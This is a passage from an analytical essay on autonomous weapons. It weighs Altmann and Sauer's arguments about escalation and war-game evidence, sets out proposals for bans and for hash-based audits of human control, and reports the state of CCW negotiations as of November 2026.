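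More experience with the weapons may not help much. Leys points out that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for a more adaptable one to defeat, and that lessons from two old systems may not apply to their successors. Altmann and Sauer concede that the mechanism would not operate against an opponent without AWS. It therefore gives no reason to oppose using the weapons against a poorly armed insurgent group, and in that case Altmann has to rely on the legal and ethical objections.

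### Market crashes and false alarms

Altmann and Sauer give two civilian examples of programs running out of control in this way. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers intervened. On 6 May 2010, share prices on the New York Stock Exchange collapsed in a "flash crash" in which high-speed computer trading played an essential role. Circuit breakers suspended the trading and stopped the collapse from spreading. Altmann and Sauer point out that there is no authority above states that could interrupt a war in the same way.

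The book is a poor example of speed, because its price climbed for weeks and the sellers could have stopped it at any time if they had looked. The stock-market crash is a better match, but share prices can recover, unlike a sunken ship. Swarms also run out of missiles, while pricing programs can keep reacting to each other indefinitely. The military case is worse in one respect, because hostile swarms might interact for the first time in the middle of a crisis, whereas trading programs interact every day and regulators can learn from small crashes.

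The Cold War analogy concerns the time people had to check warnings of an attack. American and Soviet systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack, with causes that included sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) retells the best-known case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an American attack. Officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles and several hours to check one of bombers.

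Those delays clearly helped, and two swarms at short range would not have them. False alarms would therefore lead to shooting more often, but each would probably do far less harm, because a swarm reacting to one would at first destroy only some drones, while a Cold War officer who believed one might have started a nuclear war.

### Reasons to attack on purpose

AWS could also make a planned attack more tempting because the attacker risks no soldiers, small drones are cheap, and a swarm coming from many directions at once is hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer think these factors matter in combination, and they accept that a low price alone doesn't make states more likely to use a weapon. A small drone carries at most a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna.

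Cheap drones are harder to stop in some countries than in others. CNTR Monitor, a German arms-control report, contrasts an attack on Israel, which Israeli forces said they had 99 per cent repelled, with Russia's relatively successful use of the same type of drone against Ukraine. Ukraine is large and has so many possible targets that defending them all is extremely difficult and expensive. The comparison supports the point about cheap weapons in large numbers, but it is not evidence about autonomy.

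The most serious targets would be nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms attacking missile launchers, command systems and sensors, and underwater drones following the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. They don't claim that such an attack would work, but they argue that its possibility would make nuclear-armed states more nervous and distrustful, even if an attacker had little confidence in it.

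Horowitz doubts that autonomous weapons could carry out a disarming strike. An attacker who wanted to destroy mobile missile launchers would have to track all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to the attacking forces and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines in real time would be difficult too, because underwater drones have little power and communicate badly. These are good reasons to think that a disarming strike would fail, but they are a weaker answer to Altmann and Sauer, who argue that states would fear such a strike. Horowitz agrees that states act on what they perceive.

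Horowitz also describes how a purely conventional war fought at machine speed could endanger nuclear stability. Leaders who expected to lose within hours might decide in advance to launch on warning, or might authorise local commanders to fire. But nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. Horowitz thinks there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, though NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, reports that he sees a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional military autonomy.

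China and the United States already face some pressure to strike first. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that in naval missile warfare the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, and that Chinese military doctrine relies on sudden attack. Autonomous weapons would add to this pressure, but banning them would leave much of it in place.

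### Whether losing machines calms a crisis

People react less strongly to the loss of a machine than to the loss of a crew, which counts against Altmann and Sauer's argument. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this difference with 28 people who had military experience. He assigned them at random to seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan an American response to the loss of a reconnaissance aircraft in a fictional crisis. None of the four teams that had lost an unarmed drone recommended military strikes, while all three that had lost an aircraft with four people on board did. Seven teams are too few for statistics, but the result fits the Turkish case.

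The drones in this experiment were remotely controlled, and people chose how to respond. Such restraint might end a conflict after two swarms had fought, but it couldn't stop swarms already programmed to shoot back.

Leys reaches a similar conclusion by working through imagined crises. In one, a Chinese drone harasses an American air patrol and an autonomous escort rams it. Because no pilot has died, both governments find it easier to stay calm, but also to send more patrols. Leys concludes that AWS may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports much the same view of drones in general. Both views support Altmann's claim that unmanned weapons make it easier to use force, but not his fear that the fighting would then escalate.

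A malfunction could even give a government an excuse not to retaliate. If a Russian air-defence system shot down a Turkish aircraft and Moscow blamed the software, Turkey's allies could treat it as an accident whether or not they believed the story. Leys admits that a government might still retaliate to protect its credibility. In his most worrying scenario, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships and loses contact with them. After a ceasefire, one submersible sinks a cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks. Having plenty of time to think doesn't help in this case, because nobody can recall the weapon.

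### War games with autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the war game that best supports Altmann and Sauer and published it in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which suggests that a government might remove human control during a crisis just to look determined. Because the game was exploratory, it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

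*Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, objects that nobody had properly tested the claims about "flash wars". CSIS researchers ran two games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a fictional nuclear power against a rival that followed a hidden script and became steadily more aggressive. Only one group learned how far the rival had adopted AI, and this knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how players first responded to the crisis.

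The result provides little evidence about the two swarms. With only 29 players, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed, and the experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI, not how fast the rival's weapons reacted.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested a scenario closer to the kind of accident Altmann fears. The researchers divided 214 experts into 48 teams and put them in charge of the American response to a simulated crisis near Taiwan. In the first round, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, but neither had a measurable effect on the teams' choices. In the second round, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' next moves depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate.

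The second round suggests that a misfire need not lead straight to war if people have time to judge the other side's intentions. The first round is less reassuring, since one would hope experts would be more careful with an inaccurate weapon or a badly trained crew. Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, which ended without war. Such games are about AI advising or replacing leaders, which is a separate danger from weapons that choose their own targets.

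### Which predictions have come true

Altmann continued to say that AWS did not exist after this was no longer true. In *Speed kills!*, a blog post from April 2016, Altmann and Sauer wrote that "no one has them – yet". In April 2024 Altmann still held that weapons that search an area for targets did not exist, although he allowed that early models might have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023.

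The Harpy shows this was wrong. Two weeks earlier, CNAS had called the Harpy and an American anti-ship missile "virtually indistinguishable" from lethal autonomous weapons. More accurately, armies have for some time had weapons that choose among targets of a narrow type, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often more versatile ones have been used in combat.

Creutz, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for autonomous weapons. It is difficult to count autonomous strikes because the same aircraft, depending on its software, can either steer itself into a tank its pilot has picked or search for any tank. Neither a video of the strike nor the wreckage will necessarily show whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

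Armed drones have clearly spread, as predicted, and work on autonomy is spreading too. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, illustrated its guide for diplomats with systems from American, Israeli, Chinese and South Korean companies, though the pictures don't show how autonomous each system is. The cause may differ somewhat from the one Altmann and Sauer expected. Computer Weekly attributes the worldwide development of unmanned systems to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and to China's pressure on Taiwan. Governments seem to be learning from these wars as well as reacting to what their rivals deploy.

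The prediction about escalation remains untested. No publicly known war has begun with two autonomous forces firing at each other, and the fighting in Ukraine can't show whether such forces would turn a crisis into a war, because the war had already started. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The incident didn't set off a war, but it doesn't test the prediction either, because the Reaper was remotely controlled and people on both sides had time to decide what to do next.

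## Choosing a limit and checking that states keep it

In 2013 Altmann wrote that the best outcome would be a ban on all new armed uninhabited vehicles, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. Such a ban would have covered the Reaper that crashed into the Black Sea, even though a human was flying it. Compliance would be fairly easy to inspect, because an armed drone needs a bomb bay, attachment points for missiles or a gun mount, which inspectors can see. At the time only the United States, Israel, Britain and Iran would have had to scrap types they had recently introduced. Altmann thought the first three were unlikely to agree soon and might change their minds only after a catastrophic attack. By 2024 he considered the option gone ("this train has left the station") because so many countries owned armed drones.

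His fallback is to ban autonomous attack and leave remotely controlled weapons legal. In 2013 he also wanted limits on the number of remotely controlled weapons, modelled on the European conventional forces treaty, and bans on space weapons and new kinds of nuclear-armed drones. He wanted to prohibit nearly all uninhabited vehicles smaller than 20 to 50 cm, including unarmed civilian ones, because terrorists could use them and inspectors would struggle to find them. That last proposal is less practical now that shops sell camera drones of about that size. In 2024 he asked only that states exchange information about their remotely controlled weapons.

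### What the ban would prohibit

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud set out the most detailed design in a working paper for ICRAC, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). States would promise not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapons that can select and attack targets autonomously. They would also agree to ensure that whenever a robotic weapon uses force, lethal or not, an accountable human has selected the target and decided to attack.

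The ban is easier to check if it includes development and testing. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a powerful AWS would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that a state would struggle to hide a large programme. In their 2017 article, Altmann and Sauer call for a ban on deployment and use, and mention only in a note that there are valid arguments for covering the earlier stages.

The 2013 paper is strict about what counts as a human decision. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians, and weigh the harm to civilians, without relying on a machine's assessment or even on its preprocessing of raw data. A commander who can't do so must hold fire. Read literally, this would rule out much of the AI targeting software that armies now use with a human in charge. Altmann's 2024 wording is looser and requires meaningful human control, which means that a responsible human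 understands and decides each use of force.

Altmann would exempt close-range defences from the ban, but he has defined the exception in two ways. In his 2013 article, it covered weapons that already existed in 2000, if they recognise only simple targets and a human would react too slowly. That includes torpedoes, which can sink a crewed ship. The exception he drafted with Gubrud is narrower. The system must protect people from incoming munitions, operate under human supervision, and wait for a human decision as long as safety allows. It may never attack human targets. A swarm that fires in its own defence would not qualify, because it has nobody on board to protect.

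Altmann would prefer to add the ban to the CCW as a sixth protocol. The fourth, which bans blinding laser weapons, could serve as a model, although armies want AWS much more than they wanted those lasers. If the CCW's consensus rule makes a protocol impossible, willing states could negotiate a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

### Weaker limits than a ban

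Armin Krishnan, who published a book on killer robots in 2009, argued that states were unlikely to accept a ban on AWS and could not verify one without intrusive access to the robots' software. He proposed to restrict the weapons instead:

- They could attack only inside a "kill box", an area that reconnaissance had shown to contain only military targets.
- Armies could not use them among civilians.
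- Their range and firepower would be limited.
- A safety switch would disable them after a set time or a permanent loss of communication.
- Software that learns or evolves would be illegal.

Altmann would rather have these restrictions than none. But he points out that refugees may walk into a kill box after reconnaissance has cleared it. A human might therefore have to keep watching the box, and the army would then lose much of the advantage of autonomy. A rule against learning software would be hard to define. Checking compliance would also require access to the software inside a drone, and Krishnan himself rejected a ban because it would require such access.

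Altmann didn't respond separately to the limits on range and firepower or to the safety switch. These proposals deserve more attention because inspectors can estimate range and payload from the outside. A short-range weapon with a timer could still start a fight between neighbouring swarms, but it could not sink a cruiser after a ceasefire. Krishnan himself later signed a 2010 Berlin workshop statement, co-drafted by Altmann, that called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

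In their 2017 article, Altmann and Sauer considered a moratorium, which would give researchers more time to study the risks. They thought it unwise because AWS rely on civilian technology, so any state could easily break the agreement. A state could break a ban just as easily. Altmann and Sauer concede that both would be difficult to verify, but they argue that a ban might offer enough benefits for states to invest in solving that problem.

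They also considered a code of conduct under which each state would review its new weapons more rigorously for compliance with IHL. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires such reviews, but few states carry them out and none has to share the results. A weapon could also pass its review and still make a crisis more dangerous.

The leading powers could instead agree to keep their swarms apart, or not to use AWS against nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state with AWS would accept the loss of military capability, and they note that such a deal would not address the concerns about IHL. Their first reason is weak, because a complete ban would take even more capability from the same states. A promise not to use AWS against nuclear forces seems a much smaller sacrifice, and states could make it while they argued about everything else.

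In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute criticises "ban or bust" thinking. He reports that some policymakers value political declarations or guidance on existing law as steps towards something stronger, while others fear that modest steps would use up the chance for real regulation. Altmann is closer to the second group. He expects the CCW's non-binding guidelines of 2019 to fail as soon as one important state deploys AWS. But he also suggests that states could voluntarily start keeping secure records of their attacks before any treaty exists.

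### Why inspecting the software fails

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence shared Krishnan's doubts about verification. It called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical means of verification. Altmann accepts much of this, since the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and the only difference may be a checkbox on a screen.

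Armies would consider it far too intrusive to let foreign inspectors read the code that runs their weapons. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), a post written with Altmann, points out that code can also be very hard to interpret, and that a state might obscure it on purpose. Once the inspectors had left, the army could load a different version within minutes.

Because no inspector can prove that a drone is unable to attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann propose to check human control instead. Records might show that a person ordered a particular attack. Altmann credits an early form of the idea to Peter Asaro, who presented it at the Berlin workshop. In his 2013 article, Altmann wanted states to give their records to the Red Cross shortly after each attack. He and Gubrud would give the Red Cross's role to a new treaty organisation and let a state keep its records until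 they no longer matter militarily.

Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has compliance measures. But armies lose little by giving up those weapons, while a state that secretly kept autonomous weapons might win a battle with them.

### One strike, from target to audit

The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the code no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Suppose a drone operator attacks a truck, with times invented for illustration:

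1. At 14:02:10 the operator selects the truck on the screen. The control station records the video and data on display, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. At 14:02:31 the operator orders the attack. The state keeps the recording, which runs from just before the selection until shortly after the order, in its own "black box".
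3. A "glass box" at the control station stores a hash of the recording and the time of the order. Its hardware and software are public, so inspectors can check that it works properly.
4. At 14:02:33 the drone fires a missile. A second glass box, on board the drone, registers the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
5. The control station immediately sends its hash and time stamp to the drone, where the second glass box stores them. This shows that the two were in contact.
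6. The treaty organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections or through a secure channel. They contain no usable intelligence, even if an enemy steals them.
7. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the original data. It may have picked the strike at random or because somebody raised doubts. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones.

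If the codes match, nobody has changed the data since the strike, and the time stamps show that the order came two seconds before the launch. If the drone had fired at 14:02:29, the order could not have caused the attack.

Now suppose the state has edited the video to hide that the operator saw the truck for only a moment. The new hash will differ from the stored one. Inspectors will know that the recording is not the original, but not what the state changed or whether the drone attacked on its own. A treaty would probably have to count a mismatch as a violation in itself, since otherwise a state with something to hide could just hand over a damaged file.

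The hash also can't show that a recording was genuine. If a computer gave the order and the state sealed a fake video of an operator, the codes would still match. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aim for evidence that is hard to forge. A forger would need to have a video that fits the drone's own data ready within seconds of the launch. That would have been extremely hard in 2013, but AI-generated video has made it easier.

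### Gaps that Altmann admits

Altmann describes the scheme as a general concept that still needs research, development and testing. He wants specialists to systematically study methods of cheating and work out how to include the automatic close-range defences that the ban would permit.

He also says that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need separate rules. Such a drone would send its data to the control station just before impact, and the station would compute and store both hashes. But then all the evidence would come from equipment at one place under the state's control, with no surviving glass box on the weapon to compare it with. Drones of this kind are now common in war, so this gap affects a large share of the attacks the organisation would want to check.

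Altmann has a partial answer to the problem of unrecorded attacks. States would have to register every remotely controlled weapon, and the treaty organisation could collect witness reports and search the internet for signs of violations. If it can trace an attack to a state that has no code for it, the missing code is evidence of a violation. But a random audit can only select attacks that left a code, so it will never find a secret one. A state can also deny that the weapon was its own if both sides fly similar drones.

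Inspectors might be able to tell from a swarm's behavior that it is autonomous. If many groups of drones attack independently, inspectors can ask whether the state had enough operators to control them. Altmann also treats an implausibly fast reaction as a warning sign. These checks would work best against large swarms, because a handful of autonomous drones hidden among hundreds of remotely controlled ones would look normal.

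In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann think their measures are enough for weapons that attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", but they concede that issues of strategic concern may need stronger ones. Altmann and Sauer suggest the same kind of records in their article on strategic stability. An audit months after a crisis can show who broke the rules, but it can't reassure a commander during the crisis that the swarm across the border is under human control. A government that expects a war to last a few days may also not care much about a later audit.

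### Gaps he leaves open

Neither the 2013 paper nor the 2024 article has a rule for jammed links. If jamming starts just after the operator's order, the drone may fire lawfully but never receive the control station's code, which would make the attack look autonomous. If the link fails after an operator selects a tank and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, the recording proves that a human chose that tank, but not that the drone hit the same one. Jamming also gives an army its strongest reason to cheat, because a drone that complies with the treaty can't attack a new target without a link.

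The scheme would partly expose an operator who approves attacks without judging them. The recording shows what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, so fifty approvals at two seconds each would be obvious. But comparing hashes can't establish whether the commander knew what Gubrud and Altmann say a commander must know. The treaty organisation would have to decide how many seconds are enough and whether the picture was good enough to tell a soldier from a farmer. States would resist such judgments of their military decisions far more than a check on whether a file is genuine.

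Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks. This is plausible for a large drone like the Reaper, but less plausible for cheap drones that an army uses up by the thousand, because each one would need to be registered and have some way of securing its data.

### Whether the major powers would agree

Altmann wrote in 2024 that the main problem is "the political will". He answers the objection that major powers will refuse a ban by arguing that it is in their own enlightened interest, because an arms race would leave all of them less safe. A government that understood this would want both a ban and a way to prove that it was complying.

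The argument is convincing for a state that expects its rivals to catch up quickly, but less so for one that expects to stay ahead or is already at war. Blanchard notes that autonomous weapons may help make up for a shortage of soldiers at the front, and a country under invasion has little reason to put long-term stability first.

Altmann therefore also counts on public pressure, supported by friendly governments and AI researchers. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions eventually overcame military interests and led to treaties banning them, mainly because of the civilian victims, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on AWS might still protect civilians and stigmatize the weapons. It would do little about the escalation Altmann fears, because the states most likely to have opposing swarms would not have joined.

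### Where the negotiations stand

Support for binding rules has grown since Altmann and Sauer counted 19 governments in favour of a ban in April 2017. The later figures include governments that want binding rules but not necessarily a ban, so they overstate the growth in support for a ban like Altmann's.

| Date | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 19 for a preventive ban | No count |
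| End of 2018 | 28 for a legally binding ban | About a dozen against negotiating one |
| April 2024 | More than 100 for a legally binding instrument | 10 |
| November 2026 | 98 for a binding instrument or open to negotiating one | No count, since the CCW decides by consensus |

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and support there is wider. By the end of October 2026, 163 states had backed its resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But a state can vote for such a resolution without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

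Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the protocol could have prevented machines from killing without human control or only limited them, so even this plan might have produced less than Altmann's ban. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent.

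Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed during the last night of the meeting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

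The conference agreed on 21 November that the expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it is legally binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", and the agreement does commit the group to producing a text. Løvold concludes that states which want real rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Russia and the United States will each still be able to veto a binding protocol there in 2028.
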